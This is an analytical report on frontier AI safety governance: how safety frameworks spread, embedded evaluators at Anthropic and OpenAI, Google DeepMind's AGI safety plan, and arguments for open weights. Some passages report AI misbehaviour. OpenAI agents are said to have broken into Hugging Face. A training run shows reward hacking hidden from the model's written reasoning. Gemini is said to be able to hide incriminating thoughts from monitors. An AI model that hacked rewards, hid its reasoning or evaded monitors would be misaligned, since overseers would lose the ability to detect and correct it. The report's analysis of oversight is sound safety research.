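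A trusted outsider could help close the gap by working inside the company and confirming the search. If that raised the credit from 5% to 80%, b would be $240 million and the practice would pay for itself. Alternatively, a government could fine companies that don't do the search, but the fine would have to exceed the $185 million gap. If the search cost $500 million, even perfect visibility wouldn't be enough, and only the government could make the practice spread.

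This condition doesn't depend on how much a practice reduces risk. A useless practice that impresses recruits will spread, and rivals will look for an easier version that earns most of the credit. The condition also allows standards to fall. Once every company has a practice, it no longer draws people to one company over another, and companies keep it to avoid the embarrassment of being the only one to drop it. If several drop it at about the same time, none of them faces that embarrassment.

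### How safety frameworks spread

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

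Imitation probably explains much of the early spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for the same researchers, and no law required them to act. But the jump from three companies to sixteen came at a summit between governments. Some companies that went on to publish, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi, were unlikely to be losing recruits to Anthropic, so government pressure is the more likely reason. Incidents seem to have mattered least, since nothing like the Hugging Face break-in had happened yet. Anthropic gave governments a working example of what to ask for, though the idea came from METR.

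The companies copied some parts of the frameworks more widely than others. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, some kind of oversight, and a way to update the policy. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to testing that tries to draw out everything a model can do, which takes effort and is hard for outsiders to check. This is roughly what the benefit-and-cost condition predicts. Protecting model weights from theft is expensive, yet eleven of the twelve policies include it. A company's weights are among its most valuable property, so it has good reason to guard them even if nobody is watching.

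California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains related guidance. The best evidence for Anthropic's theory is that a voluntary practice at one company became a legal duty for its competitors in about two years. However, Anthropic and its main rivals have since weakened their most demanding promises, which were to pause if safeguards fell short.

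### Outsiders inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They are a harder test for the theory because they cost more than a document and can embarrass the company.

METR had tried something similar before any company pledged it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought METR in to investigate.

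In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to permanent access of this kind. In his first pacing essay, he cites the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. He also compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and calls on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would grant the same access. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments included working with independent auditors or evaluators.

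Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require some redactions.

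The arrangement produced a public disagreement within three weeks. Anthropic's August risk report had covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's willingness to allow this disagreement shows that it wanted more than flattering reviews.

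Readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence they were missing.

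### What OpenAI copied

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation.

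The published terms give OpenAI's assessors less freedom than METR has at Anthropic:

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto a report but can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access limited to the agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
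| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it is barred from publishing results about internal-only models, which are the systems the public knows least about.

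The limits on assessors' conversations with staff have also drawn criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that staff interviews matter because employees know what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that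 assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

These restrictions came soon after a dispute over what employees may tell outsiders. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. But Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to the researchers' letter, he had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and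 had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the researchers disclosed. Either way, the dispute matters for the race to the top, because safety practices spread partly through conversations between employees of different companies, and evaluators depend on staff who feel free to talk. The three researchers feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement at OpenAI.

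### Imitation, government or incidents?

Incidents probably created the demand for embedded evaluators. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The incident was also one of Amodei's reasons for acting, so it influenced the company that acted first as well as the one that followed.

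Anthropic's pledge seems to have determined when OpenAI responded and what it promised. Altman made his commitment almost at once, and he too spoke of "employee-like access". Government influence appeared later, when OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the programme didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He thought it might well satisfy the accord but clearly fell short of that promise.

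The promise spread almost immediately, but two months later OpenAI had adopted only part of the practice. The benefit-and-cost condition helps explain the difference. Giving assessors full access demands more of a company than making a promise, and the public is less likely to notice it, because most people will never read the terms that distinguish full access from a narrower version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that within two weeks of Altman's promise OpenAI had published its own principles for assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication. That request is reasonable when a finding exposes a security hole, but it also shows a company shaping a practice to suit itself as it adopts it. The assessors' right to describe their restrictions discourages this, because it lets journalists and recruits see how the two companies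 differ.

Even Anthropic's version may be too weak to rely on heavily. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI companies, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor. METR's November review contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive question, which partly answers the objection about social ties. It doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and Amodei effectively concedes this by asking for a law.

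### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics have long said that a company that joins a race to make it safer will also make it faster. Mowshowitz says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it induces other companies to run both races. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is now winning. It has overtaken OpenAI commercially, reported two profitable quarters in a row and prepared to go public. Its rivals therefore have strong reason to speed up.

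Amodei doesn't deny the effect, but he replies that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. For example, it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had little choice.

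Whether Anthropic's influence helps depends on how much it improves safety work and how much it shortens the time available for that work. Suppose the world would otherwise have 60 months to prepare for dangerous AI, and Anthropic's influence makes everyone's safety work 20% more productive. If competition from Anthropic brings the danger forward by 5 months, the world gets the equivalent of 55 × 1.2 = 66 months of work and is better off. If it brings the danger forward by 15 months, the world gets only 54 and is worse off, with the break-even point at 10 months. Nobody knows the real values, and Anthropic's record of sacrifices doesn't reveal them, because a company can make many sacrifices and still shorten the time available.

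Anthropic's stronger reply is that most of the acceleration would have happened anyway. If OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers would have reached the same point a month or two later, Anthropic's share of the blame is small. This argument was easier to believe when Anthropic was behind its rivals, and it gets weaker the further Anthropic moves ahead.

A related complaint is that Anthropic led some early supporters to expect that it would not push the frontier. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It deployed Claude only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic would build strong models but not release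 any that were more capable than those already public.

The essay describes a trade-off, not such a rule, and warns that too much caution would leave careful researchers working only with systems far behind the best. Anthropic can fairly say that it promised to weigh acceleration, not to avoid it. But keeping research unpublished does little to slow the field if rivals can see what is possible from the products. The company recognised this in 2023, when it said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. The supporters may have read too much into the essay, but they were right that Anthropic's conduct later changed. Amodei's footnote makes the change harder to defend, because if the race to the top also works when Anthropic is in second place, the company has to show that the extra influence it gains by leading is worth the extra speed.

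### How high is the top?

Even a successful race to the top helps only if the practices at the top are good enough. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's are still badly inadequate. In his view, Amodei has to assume that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level for his strategy to make sense. If alignment is much harder than this assumption allows, the outcome could be a disaster even if every company matched Anthropic.

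Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He opposes a general halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. But he no longer expects competition between companies to be enough. By June 2026, he was writing that the measures safety advocates had concentrated on, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, were not enough, though they had seemed to be all that was possible. His September plan began with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic could adopt alone, but relied on companies to coordinate limits on the pace of AI progress, with government support. In effect, he now wants governments to impose the measures that are too burdensome for companies to adopt just because a rival has.

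Embedded evaluators could in principle tell everyone whether the industry's highest safety standards are high enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that they have much to verify yet. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but its training may have taught the model only to do well on them. More access would let evaluators see the evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have, but neither the evaluators nor the companies have a method for turning that evidence into a reliable judgement.

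## Can scientific study show that AI is safe before it becomes dangerous?

Google DeepMind's researchers hope to develop a method for showing that AI is safe before anyone has to rely on that method. They try to work out how a model could cause serious harm, test for those dangers in the laboratory, and build defences before the dangers appear in use. OpenAI also tests its models, but it plans to rely on users to find many of the failures.

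The approach reflects the career of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, ran it until August 2026 and now chairs it. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes his original plan as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. His favourite example of the second step is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. In 2025 Hassabis told the Guardian that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold.

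### A CERN for AGI

In interviews in 2025 and 2026, Hassabis said he would like an international collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to take the final steps towards AGI. At CERN, governments jointly fund machines that few of them could afford alone, and physicists from rival countries publish their results openly. Since DeepMind's early days, he had imagined that the best researchers would collaborate like this as AGI approached, and work through the last stages slowly and rigorously.

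A project like this would remove the commercial pressure that is most likely to cut testing short. CERN also offers a precedent for proving safety in advance. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, physicists examined whether its collisions could create something that would destroy the Earth. They concluded that the collider was safe, partly because cosmic rays had been causing similar or more energetic collisions for billions of years without such harm. AI researchers have no comparable natural experiment, and no theory of AI systems as well tested as particle physics.

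The comparison with CERN is weaker on politics. CERN's discoveries had little immediate commercial or military value, so its members gave up very little by sharing them. Companies that joined a CERN for AGI would give up what they expect to be the most valuable product in history.

Time is an even bigger problem. CERN's first accelerator began operating in 1957, about eight years after the first formal proposal for a European laboratory, and the Large Hadron Collider took almost 14 years from approval to first beam. For a long time Hassabis put AGI at least five to ten years away. In early 2026 he shortened this to three to five years. By October his estimate was two or three years, according to 程's account of a Wall Street Journal interview. If he is right, governments would have to set up his preferred institution almost immediately.

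### What the 2025 paper assumes

Google DeepMind can do the laboratory part of the plan without an international project. The fullest account of that part is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a 145-page paper whose 30 authors include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized parts of the plan but praised Google for writing it down and sharing it, which he considers much better than keeping a plan private.

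Engineers normally make a product safe by releasing it in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. Shah and colleagues argue that this is a bad way to deal with what they call severe harm, meaning harm serious enough to significantly damage humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation before testing one.

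But people who act before the evidence is in will sometimes prepare for the wrong danger. To waste less effort, the researchers prepare now for dangers from abilities they can already foresee, and leave the rest until they know more. They are planning for a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Five assumptions support this approach:

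1. Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
3. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.
4. AI that automates research could set off runaway acceleration.
5. General abilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. The paper calls this approximate continuity.

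Because powerful AI might arrive soon and resemble today's systems, the researchers concentrate on safeguards that a company could quickly add to its existing training methods. They expect to need AI's help in overseeing AI, since it may exceed human ability. They can reasonably put off work on some dangers if AI improves without sudden jumps, because they would then see those dangers coming.

The paper also covers what happens if the first assumption is wrong. If progress stalls, much of the research will become less relevant, but so will the danger. If a new way of building AI replaces the current one, Google DeepMind will have to fundamentally rethink its plans.

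### Smooth progress can still be fast

The paper defines continuity relative to inputs rather than calendar time, so progress can accelerate and still be continuous. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year, their successors might improve enormously in that year without any jump relative to the research effort.

Shah and colleagues have reasonable evidence for continuity in this sense. One study they cite predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Another extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 points. Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but the researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring above 90% in one step. They admit that outsiders may find ways to improve a model's performance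 after its release. One team improved results on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times, partly by giving models tools and letting them reason step by step.

For acceleration, the paper uses a simple growth model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. Then

dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. The best data come from computer chess, where an outside study put the ratio λ/β at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is probably too low for runaway growth. In the other fields it examined, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not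 statistically significant. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes it too optimistic about growth, but it also ignores new chips, which makes it too pessimistic.

This matters for Google DeepMind's plan because safety research takes calendar time. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* reports that Anthropic's first attempt at a full argument that its models would not cause catastrophic sabotage took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. If research input doubles every year, a six-month study is finished well before the next doubling. If AI shortens the doubling time to two months, input will grow eightfold during the study, and the study's conclusions will apply to a much weaker system than the latest one.

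Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research too. They expect AI to help both kinds of research about equally in the near future, because both involve writing code, running experiments and preparing data, but they say the longer term is hard to predict. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that AI was automating parts of the company's research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. If that is right, Google still had time to study its models at roughly the old pace. But METR's finding that Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold suggests that other companies may have less time.

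### Which risks the paper leaves out

The paper divides the ways AI could cause severe harm according to what drives them:

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets AI to cause harm | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure | Main focus |
| Misalignment | AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions | AI gives a convincing answer that it knows is false | Main focus |
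| Mistakes | AI causes harm without realising it | AI overloads a power line that it didn't know needed maintenance | Left out |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact | People gradually hand over political and economic control to AI | Left out |

The researchers leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already makes catastrophic accidents rare. They think a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm in military uses and in scientific research, where an AI might invent something destructive without realising it, but they leave these cases out too. They also leave out structural risks, because each needs its own solution, often including new institutions that an AI developer can't create.

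They also defer the novel dangers of superintelligence and the problem of goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it learns during use. In 2025 they thought models learned too little during a task for goal drift to be an immediate concern, and they recommended watching for improvement in this learning. That judgement needs reconsidering now that models can work on a single task for days.

The most important omission is competition between companies, a structural risk. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead, and that an attacker can switch to the least secure model. They call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. Hassabis's proposed CERN-style institution and standards body are meant to fill this gap, so the plan as a whole depends on institutions that don't exist yet.

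Reducing one of the two risks the paper covers, misalignment, can increase the other, misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that faithfully does what people want is also more useful to terrorists. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, and they recommend combining alignment with outside controls on the model and good governance.

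### Two lines of defence

To prevent misuse, Google DeepMind first tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its users, restricts access and protects its weights from theft. A separate team then tries to break these protections. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort.

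The first defence against misalignment is to train the model well. Trainers must be able to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people judging them. One proposed solution is to have two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Researchers also search for unusual situations in which the model behaves badly and add them to its training.

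The second line of defense limits the damage if training fails. The company treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust, giving it access only to what it needs and keeping records of what it does. A cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable but more expensive one.

Monitoring and access controls, the second line of defense, can't fully replace alignment. Shah and colleagues expect that if superintelligence arrives, AI systems will by then be aligning their successors. An aligned model would try its best at this work. These controls might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they can't make it do good research, and people may struggle to tell whether it has sabotaged the results. In the long run, the plan therefore depends on alignment succeeding at least once, early enough for the aligned systems to take over the work.

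The 2025 paper also warned against using a monitor's verdicts to train a model, since the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour. Google later produced evidence for a closely related danger. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the Argon report's analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The researchers looked for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. During training, signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant.

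Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving when it was getting worse. The experiment is good evidence for Google DeepMind's scientific approach, because researchers predicted a way oversight could fail and then measured something very similar in a harmless setting. It also shows that one of the easiest ways to check on a model can stop working without any visible sign.

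### Turning tests into an argument for safety

Google DeepMind wants to combine its evidence into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. The simplest kind is an argument that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. The company's researchers made such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. They argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals would need both great skill at stealth and a good understanding of its own situation to do severe harm, and that Gemini fell short on one or the other in their tests.

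That argument weakens as models become more capable, and Shah and colleagues warned that it might soon stop applying. A company could then argue that its monitors would catch a dangerous model in time, provided that the monitors don't collude with it. It could also use the training process as evidence that the model has the right goals, but it would have to show that the model keeps those goals in situations it didn't encounter in training. The most convincing argument would come from understanding the model's internal workings well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. The researchers said they were far from being able to do this.

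The Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy for control or alignment at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, although it had read the 2025 paper and summarised it in some detail. Shah and colleagues themselves call the 145-page paper a research agenda and a roadmap, with many problems still to solve, so the finding is less harsh than it may seem. A full strategy would also need to specify how much evidence is enough and what the company would do if the research didn't produce that evidence.

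### Does the evidence arrive in time?

For the plan to work, researchers must find a danger before a model reaches people it could harm, and their tests must predict how the model will behave in situations they didn't test. Outsiders also need to see the results early enough to question them. Google's record on publishing results was poor in early 2025 but has since improved.

On 25 March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limits and how it was tested. Google released a card about three weeks later, but it was short and contained little about dangerous abilities. A fuller version followed at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the promises it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

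Google replied that the March version was an experimental release meant to gather feedback, and that it would publish documentation at the full launch. It also said that it had kept its Seoul commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers. Google may well have had good evidence of safety in March. But people outside the company were already using the model, experimental or not, and couldn't examine that evidence.

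Google has published more since then. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks, came out in November, the same month as the model. The report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long. It covers outside testing for weapons-related knowledge, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and Google examined whether the model recognises tests or deliberately does badly on them.

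Google was also more cautious in releasing Argon. *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור* (גינזבורג, 2026) reported on 1 October that only security experts and selected partners would have access at first. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, describes Google's approach to the model's safety.

Even prompt and thorough documents can only cover what researchers thought to test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the reasoning it writes out better than any other current model. A model with that skill could hide incriminating thoughts from a monitor. Nobody knew Gemini had this skill when Google released it, because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet.

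### Will the parent company wait?

Google is in some ways the ideal sponsor for patient research. It earns enormous profits from advertising, so, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, it doesn't need to sell AI models to survive. But AI also threatens its search business, and its shareholders expect it to keep up with competitors.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google DeepMind was under pressure in August 2026. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch target. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar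 Pichai.

Hassabis may have more time for long-term strategy in his new role, but he no longer runs the team that builds the models, so his statements about caution are a weaker guide to what Google will do than they were a year earlier. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found a research company. He told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

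### Hassabis and Google on slowing down

Hassabis has long been open to slowing down if others do too. At Davos in January 2026 he said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined it. By July he was calling for "urgent action", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, and describing the time left before AGI as a precious window.

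When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, Musk and Altman backed him within hours, and Hassabis followed that evening. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Hassabis's post, which said that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through". Hassabis did not commit Google to limiting its pace.

His comments on regulation that autumn were harder to reconcile. In the October interview, as 程 reports it, he said that it would be a mistake to regulate something people don't yet fully understand, because bad rules do more harm than no rules. On 1 December he backed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human instruction. According to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), Hassabis called for human oversight and for safety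 standards that change as the technology does. He may prefer adaptable standards to fixed laws, which would fit his view of AI as a science still in progress. But if regulators have to wait until people understand AI, and AGI is two or three years away, the rules could easily arrive too late.

Google did not appear to be slowing its releases. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the company's next frontier model on 28 October, four weeks after Argon, and described it as Google's strongest yet, with leading abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Google released the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

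## Does giving everyone powerful AI stop a few from dominating?

Under Google DeepMind's plan, a few experts at one company judge when a model is safe enough for everyone else. Supporters of open distribution see this as the main danger. They argue that if a few companies or governments control the most powerful technology in history, nobody else will be strong enough to stop them from abusing it. They would rather give many people and organisations AI systems of similar strength, so that they can defend themselves and check one another.

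### An argument OpenAI made first

OpenAI's founders made this argument in December 2015, when they set up a non-profit laboratory partly because they feared that Google would otherwise dominate AI. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and to be spread as widely and evenly as was safe. Altman and Musk, the first co-chairs, told the journalist Steven Levy that many AI systems in many hands would contain the occasional bad actor better than a single system far more powerful than the rest.

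OpenAI's commitment to openness soon weakened. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever told his colleagues in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the result but saw no need to share the science. OpenAI published the email eight years later. When journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a possible US ban on Chinese open models in July 2026, he replied that the company believes in "access", according to Fortune (2026). Access can also mean paying to use a closed model, which is what OpenAI mainly sells.

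Zuckerberg took up the older argument in a July 2024 letter about Meta's open Llama models. He argued that open models are safer because many outsiders can examine them, and that they keep power from concentrating. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check malicious users. A year later he was more guarded, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Life After Llama* recounts that Meta kept the weights closed when it launched Muse Spark, its first model in a year, in April 2026.

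The argument returned that summer in two versions. The Nvidia letter, which was mainly about business and security, pointed out that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, so an economy that relied on a few of them would be vulnerable if any one failed. Zuckerberg made a bolder claim about superintelligence, first in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July and then at length on 10 August, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody, because people's values conflict. He would rather have many, each serving a different person or business. For example, someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win a bad case, but if both sides had one, the merits would count for more than they do today.

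Meta, like Nvidia, would profit from this future. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's August essay and none of "advertising", though advertising pays for Meta's computing power.

### Open weights, cheap access and personal assistants

Zuckerberg's case combines three offers: open weights, cheap access to closed models, and personal assistants. People can run an open-weights model on their own machines, and nobody can take it away from them. Cheap access to a closed model gives them the same answers, but the company can raise the price, change the model or cut them off. A personal assistant works towards its user's goals, but if it runs on a company's servers, the user depends on that company to keep it doing so. Only open weights reduce the power of the company that built the model. If everyone used the same company's cheap assistant, AI would be widely available,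 but that one company would control it.

Meta's releases support cheap access the most. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Zuckerberg attacked other companies' "very high margins" when Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1 below comparable models. According to DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, customers who let Meta train on their data pay $0.10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for Muse Spark 1.2, less than a tenth of the standard price. Meta's most capable models, which it announced on 12 October in *Muse Wonder* (2026), are also closed, so customers can use them only through Meta's own services.

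Meta supports open weights, but it doesn't release its best models that way. In August it released Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as a small model for people's own computers, under a permissive licence. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It is much larger, but two top-end Apple desktop computers can run it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, places it behind the best Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Lambert also criticises the licence, under which companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so developers can't be sure they may train other models on them.

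Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

The universal personal assistant is still mostly a promise. Zuckerberg says Meta will offer free versions to billions of people, with a private mode that even Meta can't see into, but Muse Wonder will reach paying subscribers first. Users who want more computing power will bid for it in an auction. Zuckerberg expects the auction to keep prices low, but it will also give the most intelligence to the highest bidders.

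Meta therefore lets others use its best models but gives them control only over weaker ones. Because Muse Wonder is on sale, this is consistent with Zuckerberg's warning that the most dangerous companies are those that keep powerful models for themselves. But it falls well short of the future he described in 2024, in which everyone would hold similar models.

### What a hundredfold difference in computing power does

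For open distribution to prevent domination, three premises have to be true:

1. Defenders gain at least as much from powerful AI as attackers do.
2. Unequal computing power doesn't recreate the concentration that shared weights were supposed to prevent.
3. Safeguards survive when people modify a model, or society can do without them.

The second premise is doubtful because two groups with the same weights can use very different amounts of intelligence. Suppose a criminal gang and a large software company download the same model, but the company has 100 times as much computing power and so runs 100 times as many copies. Both search the company's software for security flaws. If the gang would take 100 months on average to find a particular flaw, the company would take one month, so the company would find it first 100 times out of 101.

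If the software has 10 flaws and the company can install each fix immediately, the gang has about a 9% chance of finding at least one flaw in time to use it. If the gang had as much computing power as the company, its chance would be 99.9%. This supports Zuckerberg's position, because sharing a model with criminals is much less dangerous if defenders have far more computing power to run it. In his August essay, he expects police, armies and other defenders to have this advantage, and sometimes better models too.

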